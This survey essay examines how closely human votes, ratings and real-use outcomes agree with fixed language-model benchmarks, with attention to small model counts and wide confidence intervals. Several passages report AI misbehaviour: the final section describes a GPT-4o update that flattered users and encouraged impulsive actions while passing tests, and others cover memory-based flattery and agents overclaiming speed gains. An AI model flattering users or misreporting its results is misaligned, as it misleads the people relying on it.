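Many studies that compare human judgements with fixed tests include fewer than ten models, which limits what they can show however many votes they collect. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compares 160 test scores with 55 human scores, but all 8,800 resulting correlations come from the same four models.

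### Four sizes of one model

The four models were versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A total of 2,104 people compared their answers with GPT-3.5's on 11,291 single-turn samples and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each pair of answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The prompts included recipes, factual questions, code, and attempts to draw out harmful answers. The 55 human scores are averages for different types of prompt. The 160 test scores come from MMLU, HumanEval and other well-known tests, with many subtests counted separately.

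Most test scores correlated strongly with most human scores. But on safety, adversarial dishonesty and adversarial harmfulness, models with better test scores tended to get worse human ratings. Human ratings of language assistance (such as making a sentence friendlier) and open question answering had little relation to most test scores. The result for open question answering surprised Schaeffer and colleagues, because some of their tests consisted of open questions.

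With only four models, a strong correlation is weak evidence. If two sets of four scores are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Half will be above 0.5 or below −0.5, and one in five will be above 0.8 or below −0.8. A correlation has to reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Having 8,800 correlations doesn't solve this, because an oddity in one model affects them all.

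The models also differed mainly in size, so general improvement could explain much of the agreement. The study is reasonable evidence that enlarging Llama 2 improved both its test scores and its ratings, but it can't show whether the tests would correctly rank similar models from rival developers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to look for underlying patterns in the table of correlations. They found three non-zero singular values and interpreted them as three dimensions of performance, including general ability and safety. But four models can't produce more than three, and random scores would also have given three, because calculating a correlation subtracts the average from each set of four scores and leaves only three numbers free to vary.

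They then predicted the human scores from the test scores, fitting about 150 weights to three models and testing the result on the fourth. The predictions were fairly accurate, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from them. Model size alone might have predicted the ratings as well, since the four models form a natural sequence.

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two explanations for the negative results on safety. More capable models may be easier to talk into bad behaviour, or the safety tests may be poor. Another possibility is that most of the 160 scores measured ability, which is different from safety.

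Agreement can be high when people judge the same behaviour that a test measures. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether assistants with long-term memory misuse what they remember, such as by bringing it into an unrelated conversation or using it to flatter the user. Six people made 150 judgements of eight models. The models they preferred had lower automatically measured failure rates, with correlations of −0.90 for misplaced memories and −0.88 for flattery. Correlations that strong across eight models are unlikely to be due to chance, but 150 judgements are too few to measure the gaps between models precisely.

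### Coding in use

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes inside a code editor. Its free extension showed developers two completions for the code they were writing, each from a different model. Accepting the upper one with Tab or the lower one with Shift+Tab counted as a vote. In three months, 1,642 developers cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared.

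The developers' ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with Arena's votes on coding and 0.48 with its votes overall. Its correlations with three fixed tests were 0.10 (LiveBench), −0.15 (LiveCodeBench) and −0.10 (BigCodeBench). Chi and colleagues conclude that human feedback measures something the fixed tests do not.

Chance could explain any one of these figures, and even the contrast between 0.62 and 0.10. To be significant at the 5% level, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.65 with ten models and about 0.74 with eight. The fixed tests covered at least eight of the ten models. The three low figures also don't confirm one another much, because they all use the same ranking of the same few models by the same developers.

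Still, the study is strong evidence against very close agreement. If the true correlation between a fixed test and developers' choices were 0.9, a result near zero would be very unlikely, even with only eight models. The true correlation may be moderate or absent, but it is probably well below the 0.8 or higher that some tests had reached with general chat votes.

Chi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the different tasks. Developers used the extension in 103 programming languages, mostly to fill a gap in existing code. Only 40% of Arena's coding prompts contained any code, and 2.6% asked the model to fill a gap.

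But the format may have mattered as much as the tasks. Many chat models did badly at gap-filling at first, mostly because they repeated the surrounding code or formatted the answer wrongly. Chi and colleagues wrote a new prompting scheme, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a gap-filling test from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. The votes therefore partly measured how well each model handled an unfamiliar format. Comparing the votes with a fixed gap-filling test that uses the same prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the format.

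The ten models are now old, and developers increasingly give whole tasks to coding agents. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared three automatic rankings of five recent models with Agent Arena, which ranks agents using real users' sessions rather than preference votes. Arena initially averaged five signals. Three reflected users' opinions: whether they approved of the result, whether they praised or complained about it, and whether they accepted corrections. The other two were how quickly the agent recovered from failed commands and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

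| Model | Agent Arena | DeepSWE (no user) | SWE-Together (simulated user) | SWE-WhatIf (simulated user) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Kendall's tau with Agent Arena | – | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

SWE-WhatIf starts from recorded sessions between developers and agents. A language model extracts what the developer wanted and what made them object, then plays that developer while a new agent attempts the task. The score combines the share of goals the agent met with the effort it demanded:

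score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

Both counts leave out the opening request. If an agent meets 60% of the goals, and the real user sent seven further messages but the simulated one needed five, the score is 60 × 8/6 = 80. Opus and Sonnet met almost the same share of goals (65.3% and 65.1%). Opus came first because it needed slightly fewer messages, an average of 6.4 compared with 6.7.

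Kim and colleagues suggest that their ranking may better reflect how real users judge agents. That is plausible, but five models provide little evidence for it. Compared with Agent Arena, SWE-WhatIf reversed one of the ten pairs of models, while DeepSWE reversed two and tied one. One or two close results could account for the whole difference between 0.80 and 0.53.

The leading coding agents are also hard to rank with fixed tests. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed 254 published SWE-bench entries. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten entries all solved the same 285 of the 500 problems and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguished them. Changing the scaffold around one model moved its score by up to 29.8 percentage points, while the scores of the top thirty entries spanned only 8.8 points.

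### General chat from 2024 to 2026

Comparisons with Arena's ordinary chat votes usually include more models. In 2024, *Auto-Arena* compared several tests with Arena's English votes for nine models, chosen from Arena's top 30 to represent the popular model families.

| Test | Scoring | Spearman correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Fixed metrics on six tests | −0.15 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Answer key | 0.37 |
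| MMLU | Answer key | 0.56 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | LLM judge | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 0.83 |
| ArenaHard | LLM judge | 0.86 |
| Auto-Arena | Panel of LLM judges | 0.92 |

The tests scored by LLM judges agreed with human votes much more closely than the answer-key tests did, as expected of tests designed to imitate human preference. Agreement is harder to reach here than in studies of wider ranges of models, but that applies to both kinds of test, so the narrow range alone doesn't explain the difference.

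However, the number of models behind each figure probably varied. With nine models and no ties, Spearman's rho can be 0.817 or 0.833 but nothing in between, so MT-Bench's 0.829 could not have come from nine untied models, though it could have come from six. With so few models, the differences among the judged tests mean little, and so do the gains that *Auto-Arena* reports from its refinements. Its correlation was 0.87 without debates between the models and 0.88 without discussion among the judges, but swapping a few neighbouring models in the ranking would produce changes of that size.

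In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024) translated five tests into 20 languages by machine. They compared the average scores of 17 openly available models with Arena votes for the seven languages with enough votes, plus English. The Spearman correlations were 0.86 for Polish, 0.81 for Portuguese, 0.78 for Spanish, 0.75 for French, 0.74 for German, 0.67 for Italian, 0.62 for English and 0.43 for Czech. The Czech correlation is significant only on the one-sided test used in the study, since the usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.08.

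Translated tests agreed with votes better than the English originals did. One reason could be that some models knew mostly English. They would do badly in Polish on both measures, which would widen the range of quality and raise the correlation. Thellmann and colleagues suggest that contamination may explain the gap on HellaSwag, a common-sense test whose correlation with votes was 0.43 in English and 0.85 in Polish. With 17 models, some of the variation between languages is also due to chance.

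MMLU agreed best with votes in this study. TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, agreed worst, with Pearson correlations of 0.34 in German, 0.36 in French and 0.45 in Spanish. Voters may not notice the errors it tests for, or it may measure truthfulness badly.

A larger comparison from March 2026, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues), found much lower agreement than the judged tests had shown in 2024. It covered 22 models, including reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and used ArenaHard 2.0, which has 500 hard questions and 250 creative writing prompts. To save money, such tests usually compare every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. The researchers tried each of the 22 models as the anchor and also had the judge compare every possible pair.

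With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rankings from a single anchor had an average tau of 0.90 with the judge's own full ranking, but only 0.48 with Arena's human ranking. A tau of 0.48 means that the two rankings put about 26% of pairs of models in opposite orders. Agreement with the human ranking varied by anchor, from a tau of 0.32 for o3 to 0.58 for Qwen3 32B. The o3 model was too strong to be a good anchor. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the others compared.

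A better anchor would not have closed the gap with human voters. The single-anchor rankings are so close to the judge's full ranking that the full ranking's tau with the human ranking must be roughly 0.5. Comparing every pair would therefore have barely improved agreement with people, while requiring about ten times as many comparisons. The judge, the prompts, or both differed systematically from Arena's voters.

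ArenaHard's reported Spearman correlation with Arena was 0.95 in 2024. A tau of 0.48 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of roughly 0.67. The models, judge, prompts and human votes all changed between the two comparisons, so nobody can attribute the fall to reasoning models or any other single cause. But the 2024 figure is no longer a reliable guide to how well an LLM judge matches Arena.

Another study shows that a high overall correlation can hide poor agreement among the strongest models. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) has models judge contests between other models and scores each judge by how consistently it prefers the same contestant. Across a wide range of models, this score correlated with Arena scores at 0.91. Within three groups of similar models, the correlation was 0.74 for the weakest, 0.76 for the middle and 0.12 for the strongest.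 Predicting a model's Arena score this way gave an average error of 35 points, which is more than the 26 points between first and tenth place on Arena's text board in late November 2026.

### Agents that use computers and search the web

In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to set tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical virtual machines, and the person watched both recordings before voting. After removing duplicates, off-topic requests and very weak agents, the researchers had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents.

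The paper reports "striking ranking reversals relative to static benchmarks", but it compares only five agents on OSWorld, a fixed test of desktop tasks, and four on each of two web tests. On OSWorld the two rankings agreed fairly well and differed only in the middle three places. Tau is 0.8 or 0.6, depending on which of the paper's two orders one uses, because its leaderboard puts UI-TARS-1.5 third and OpenAI's Operator fourth, while its comparison chart reverses them. For the two web tests, tau lies between 0 and 0.33, but four agents form only six pairs.

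A more notable reversal, outside the five, involved CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click. It had a leading reported score of 60.1% on a revised version of OSWorld but came fifth in the votes, and people judged 41.8% of its attempts correct. It received only 110 votes, so its exact rank is uncertain.

Results vary even more for research agents, which search the web and write up what they find. *DR-Arena* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between its automatic ranking and votes from Search Arena, where people compare answers that draw on web searches. With six models, that means the two rankings differ only by one swap between neighbours. A test based on live news reached 0.20 on four models, and two other research tests had negative correlations. Two rankings of four models can match exactly by chance one time in 24, and a low or negative correlation is just as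 uninformative. DR-Arena's result is more convincing, but it comes from the benchmark's own makers.

### Speech

Two studies of voice models reached apparently opposite results. Li, Held and colleagues (*Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, 2025) collected 7,500 votes from 484 paid participants, who spoke a request and chose between two written answers. The votes produced a ranking of six systems, and none of 20 fixed speech tests had a rank correlation (tau) above 0.33 with it. Several tests combined explained 30% of the variation in preferences.

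With only six systems, each result is weak evidence by itself, but together they are more persuasive. If a test ranked six systems at random, its tau would exceed 0.33 about 14% of the time, so two or three of 20 unrelated tests should have done so by luck, but none did. In a separate analysis, two tests significantly predicted preferences, one on answering spoken questions and one on guessing the speaker's age. But every system did worse than chance at guessing age, so we can probably learn little from the second result about what makes a good assistant.

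Gan and colleagues found much better agreement, with a correlation of 0.85 between test scores and ratings for seven voice assistants. Their 40 tasks included dialogue, following instructions and using tools, and most of their participants had a goal to complete in conversation. Li and colleagues' tests included detecting sarcasm and identifying traits of the speaker, but half of a sample of their participants' requests were questions about facts. The closer match between tests and use in Gan and colleagues' study may explain much of the difference.

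The range of models affects the agreement here too. Without the two assistants that people rated lowest, the correlation in Gan and colleagues' published averages falls from 0.85 to about 0.49.

### The results side by side

This table gives agreement as Pearson's r, Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. The last column gives a rough 95% interval for each result, calculated from the number of models as if they were a random sample of similar models. The intervals don't account for noise in the votes and tests.

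| Study | Models | Human judgements | Compared with | Agreement | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 4 | Ratings against GPT-3.5 | 160 test scores | r mostly high, negative for safety | −0.45 to 1.00 for an r of 0.9 |
| Chi and colleagues | Up to 10 | Developers' choices | Arena coding votes | rho 0.62 | −0.04 to 0.90 |
| Chi and colleagues | 8 to 10 | Developers' choices | Three fixed coding tests | rho −0.15 to 0.10 | −0.78 to 0.76 |
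| *Auto-Arena* | About 9 | Arena votes | MMLU | rho 0.56 | −0.18 to 0.90 |
| *Auto-Arena* | About 9 | Arena votes | ArenaHard | rho 0.86 | 0.43 to 0.97 |
| Thellmann and colleagues | 17 | Arena votes in English | Average of five tests | rho 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.85 |
| Thellmann and colleagues | 17 | Arena votes in Polish | Average of five tests | rho 0.86 | 0.63 to 0.95 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 22 | Arena votes | ArenaHard 2.0 with an LLM judge | tau 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.68 |
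| *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* | Wide range | Arena votes | Consistency as a judge | r 0.91, but 0.12 among the strongest | – |
| Li and colleagues | 6 | Votes on answers to speech | Best of 20 speech tests | tau 0.33 | −0.52 to 0.85 |
| Gan and colleagues | 7 | Ratings of voice assistants | 40 audio tasks | r 0.85 | 0.27 to 0.98 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 | Votes on computer use | OSWorld | tau 0.6 or 0.8 | −0.54 to 0.98 |
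| Kim and colleagues | 5 | Agent Arena signals | DeepSWE | tau 0.53 | −0.61 to 0.95 |
| Kim and colleagues | 5 | Agent Arena signals | SWE-WhatIf | tau 0.80 | −0.19 to 0.98 |
| *DR-Arena* | 6 | Search Arena votes | DR-Arena | rho 0.94 | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| *PersistBench* | 8 | Votes by six people | Automatic rate of misplaced memories | r 0.90, sign reversed | 0.52 to 0.98 |

The intervals are so wide that most of the seemingly contradictory results are compatible. For example, both speech studies could be consistent with moderate agreement. Only the comparisons with 17 or 22 models estimate agreement with much precision, and they all concern general chat.

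Human votes and benchmarks agree most when the models differ greatly in quality, or when the benchmark closely imitates what the voters do. Agreement tends to fall sharply among the strongest models.

There is less evidence on coding in real use and on safety. Results from Copilot Arena suggest that rankings from real use probably did not agree closely with the fixed coding tests of the time, but the comparisons of coding agents are too small to show whether newer tests agree more closely. For safety, the negative results come from four sizes of one model, while PersistBench found strong agreement on two specific kinds of misbehaviour. Evaluators should therefore test the specific safety behaviour they care about and not assume that a good general score covers it.

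### Explanations that researchers have tested

Most studies suggest reasons for disagreement without testing them. Wang and colleagues went further by recording what each computer agent did and whether the person thought the result was correct.

One study tested whether the mix of tasks matters by using GPT-4o to sort 1,000 of its users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't, then checking the labels by hand. Ranking the agents separately on each group changed the order. UI-TARS-1.5, which ranked higher on OSWorld than in the votes, did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in both groups. This is good evidence that the mix of tasks explains some of the disagreement between the votes and the benchmark, because people judged the agents the same way in both groups. But each group had fewer votes than the whole, so some of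 the change in order is noise.

A second possibility is that voters care about something other than correctness. In the published results for all 12 agents, the vote ranking closely follows correctness as users see it, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.96 between the vote scores and the share of attempts that people marked correct. However, the voters also supplied the correctness labels, and Hosking and colleagues found that a general impression of an answer can affect how people judge its accuracy. A program or an independent expert would have to check the results to show whether voters reward work that is really correct.

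Speed seems to matter less. When people marked both agents correct, neither fewer steps nor faster steps consistently won more votes. Asking the user for help was more closely linked to votes. Agents that asked one or two questions won most often, and those that asked none or many won less. This is only an association, since agents may ask questions on particular kinds of task, or better agents may know when to ask. But it could help explain why tests without users miss something, since they can't reward a useful question.

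Kim and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They divided their 58 coding tasks by whether the user made requests that arose only from what happened during the session, such as a failed test. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks without such requests and fourth on the 23 with them. It also ranked first when the opening request was detailed and third when it was brief. These ranks are uncertain because each model attempted each task only once, but they suggest that a test with complete instructions may favour different models from a real working session.

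Li and colleagues read 100 explanations people gave for their votes on speech systems. The level of detail came up in 31%, helpfulness in 24% and accuracy in only 11%. Among dissatisfied users in Gan and colleagues' study, 43% complained of a robotic speaking style and 9% of poor speech recognition. Yet the same users' overall satisfaction correlated more strongly with how well the assistant did the task (0.78) than with how natural it sounded (0.63). People may complain about what they notice most, even when something else affects their rating more.

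None of these studies separates the effect of the tasks from the effect of the judging. An evaluator could do so by having people vote on models' answers to the fixed benchmark's questions, and having experts write answer keys for a sample of the voters' prompts. If votes and answer keys agree on the same prompts but the two sets of prompts rank the models differently, the tasks cause the difference in rankings. If votes and answer keys disagree on the same prompts, they measure different things.

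## Checking votes and tests against results in use

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B, but B does better on a fixed test. More votes and more test items will make both results more certain, but an organisation still won't know which model to use. To find out, someone has to measure how well people do the job with each model.

The outcome used to check votes and benchmarks might be whether a patient chose the right kind of care, how long a programmer took to finish a task, or whether the person who maintains a software project accepted a code change. A thumbs-up from the user doesn't count, because it is another expression of preference. The outcome also shouldn't share a scoring rule with either measure. If "success" means passing the benchmark's own tests, the benchmark will look like a good predictor even if it isn't one. The models also need similar users and tasks, and the best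 way for researchers to arrange this is to assign models to people at random.

### Tests, approval and time saved

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recorded all three kinds of evidence for the same models. In the study, 243 programmers, mostly students, had 35 minutes to work through short coding tasks. Some had no AI help, and the rest had one of seven models, which either completed their code or answered questions in a chat window. The table lists the models from lowest to highest coding benchmark score, and its figures for time saved combine the two forms of help.

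| Model | Change from 400 seconds per task without AI | Completions accepted | Chat answers copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 seconds | – | – |

CodeLlama 34B ranked above the 7B version on the benchmarks and saved programmers more time. Ranking the models by how often programmers accepted and copied their output would have reversed the order. Some programmers complained that the larger model's completions ignored their existing code, and its chat answers took about ten seconds to arrive, compared with five for the smaller model.

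This favours the tests only modestly. The two CodeLlama models' acceptance rates did not differ significantly, and accepting a completion differs from choosing between two answers. Some of the tasks also came from HumanEval, and a task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests, so the outcome measure resembled the benchmarks.

Neither measure helped much in choosing between the best models. GPT-4o had the highest test scores and the highest helpfulness rating, but its users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5's. Among chat models, GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with a confidence interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. Most conditions had only 25 to 35 people, too few to rank similar models reliably.

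### Turning test questions into conversations

MMLU gives a model the whole question and all four options, but real users decide for themselves what to tell it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much this difference matters by giving 396 MMLU questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning to paid participants. The participants had to find each answer with the help of an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and could ask it whatever they liked. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

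When the researchers gave the questions directly to the models, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used the chatbots from the start, and to 5 when they tried each question alone before using a chatbot. GPT-4o ranked first each time, but the size of the gap could still affect which model a buyer chooses, since someone who would refuse a 25-point loss in accuracy might accept a 5-point loss for a much cheaper model.

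Only 34% of conversations worked like a benchmark, with the person entering the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations where the person got a question wrong even though GPT-4o always answered it correctly alone. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of them. People had often asked a slightly different question or left out a necessary fact. But they also caught some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's. Adding a person lowered accuracy on 57% of questions for GPT-4o and raised it on 15%. For Llama, it lowered accuracy on 39% and raised it on 44%.

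Across questions, the accuracy of the models working alone correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using them. Noise can't explain such a low correlation, since the researchers calculated that it would have been 0.88 to 0.94 if people had simply matched the models' accuracy. The test was therefore poor at predicting which questions people would get right. This is little evidence of whether the test ranks models well, because the study had only two.

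When the models had to answer test questions with a single letter, their scores differed from the scores of people using them by an average of 21 points. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could answer in their own words, a change evaluators can make without recruiting anyone.

### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three randomly chosen groups used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches and trusted health sites. Each group gave 600 responses.

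| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions people named, average (95% interval) | Model alone picks the right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 | 55.5% |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 | – |

People using the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, similar to the difference between 33% and 46%. Chatbot users chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

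Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The models then suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which only 34% were correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. One participant relied on the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident", much as assertive answers misled the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study. In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

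A different model came first at each stage. Llama 3 named conditions best when the models worked alone, Command R+ mentioned them most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users named the most. These differences are small compared with the margins of error, so they don't prove that the order changed. The clearer result was that people using none of the three models named more of the relevant conditions than people using one. Votes or tests that only compare models with one another could not have shown this.

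The researchers also checked whether exam questions could have predicted the results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people using them did in the matching scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

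Noise probably explains some of the missing correlation. Only ten questions covered the brain bleed and six covered tinnitus, and a score of 80% on ten questions has a margin of error of about 25 points. As in ChatBench, the comparison is also mainly between topics rather than models. But noise can't explain why the models did so much better alone than people did with their help.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A more recent study of biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), still found that models alone outscored non-experts using models on most tests. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, models alone scored 60.5% and non-experts using models scored 42.2%. But working with a person can also help. On questions from the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, the non-experts scored 27.8%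 and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

### Simulated users

Trials with real people are slow, so many evaluators have a language model play the user, as in SWE-WhatIf. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far better than real people. They were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their scores weakly predicted in which scenarios real people would choose the right action, and did not predict which conditions real people would name.

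In ChatBench, training a user simulator on real conversations raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. However, testing Llama without a simulated user already gave a correlation of 0.61, so the trained simulator added very little for Llama.

A simulator that inflates every model's score equally could still rank the models correctly, but few researchers have checked whether simulators do. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated and real customers on retail service tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer, according to a summary in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026). That would be enough to reorder agents with similar scores if the effect differed between agents, but the study tested only one agent, GPT-4o. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in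 User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) advises researchers to report whether the ranking of agents stays the same with real people, although its own human study also used a single agent model.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) presents a framework that scores simulators on whether they rank agents correctly. An LLM judge labels each user reaction, and an agent gains a point when the user accepts its work or ends the session and loses one when the user corrects or rejects its work. The framework then uses Kendall's tau to compare the resulting ranking with a reference ranking. In the published application, the reference ranking was based on real users' reactions, and the same judge labelled both these and the simulated ones. If that judge misreads polite complaints as acceptance, the mistake will appear in both rankings and make them agree more.

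### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct comparison because people can review the same work that automated tests check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), 38% of the model's attempts passed the tests written by the projects' developers. METR's staff then read 15 of the code changes and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

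Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The 18 tasks had originally taken developers an average of 1.3 hours, so the model's work might still have saved time.

In a larger follow-up, METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know which were which, and accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 points higher with SWE-bench's automatic grader than with the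 maintainers.

The human baseline is uncertain, since 68% of 47 changes has a margin of error of about 13 points. A model's adjusted score of 50% could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%, and METR's intervals don't account for this uncertainty. The uncertainty doesn't affect the order of the models, because METR divides all their rates by the same baseline.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or ignoring a project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or failed to solve the reported problem. The models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of better work. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the automatic tests. A small check supported this assumption, although OpenAI has found overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified.

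Readers can compare the models' order using the time horizons that METR estimates in its appendix. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time.

| Model | Horizon by automatic grader | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
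| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last. Kendall's tau between the two orders is only about 0.3. The estimates are rough, because SWE-bench's tasks don't vary much in length and the automatic grader scored the top three models almost equally, with 63, 61 and 60 passing changes. GPT-5's fall is still probably at least partly real, since METR also found its code quality substantially worse than the Claude models'. The other changes in order could easily be noise.

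This supports adding human judgement to automatic tests, but not necessarily adding preference votes. The maintainers knew the projects and examined each change as they would in a normal review, while Copilot Arena's voters typically took a few seconds. A fixed test can also apply experts' standards. The AI company Cognition had maintainers write the grading criteria for its benchmark, as The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes.

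### Problems with outcome measures

The maintainers in METR's study were making hypothetical decisions. Public code sites hold far more real decisions, but these are hard to turn into a ranking. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), OpenAI's Codex has the highest share of changes accepted, at 83%, and Copilot the lowest, at 45%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) adjusts the merge rates with a statistical model and puts Claude ahead of Codex.

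Such reversals can happen because agents work on different projects. Suppose lenient projects accept 90% of agent A's changes and 92% of agent B's, while strict projects accept 50% of A's and 55% of B's. B does better in both, but if A does 80% of its work in lenient projects and B only 20%, A's overall rate is 82% and B's is about 62%.

A merge may not show that the code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes in which AI agents tried to make software faster. The share accepted rose with the agent's past record in the project, from about a third to 70%, while the content of the fix made little detectable difference. The researchers re-ran 30 of the merged changes. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine gave no significant gain or made things worse. A merge is therefore partly another human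 judgement, which can be mistaken in the same ways as a vote.

Randomised trials avoid the problem of different projects, but selective participation can distort them. When METR tried to repeat an earlier trial of whether AI makes experienced developers faster, some developers refused to take part and others kept certain work out of the study. METR concluded in its February 2026 progress report that the raw results probably understate the benefit of AI and that the method has become unreliable.

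Trials that only compare models should be easier to recruit for, because nobody has to work without AI. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no AI. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and got better grades from expert reviewers. Merali's second experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covered over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time they needed by about 8%. But newer models didn't improve the quality of their work, even though the models' own output got better.

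These two experiments come closest to checking votes and tests against results in use, but Merali compared the results with computing power and release date instead of votes and test scores. Someone could look up the 13 models' Arena scores and benchmark results to see which better predicts time saved, though 13 models would give only a rough answer.

### When users and tests both approved

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch.

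Results from OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like the update.

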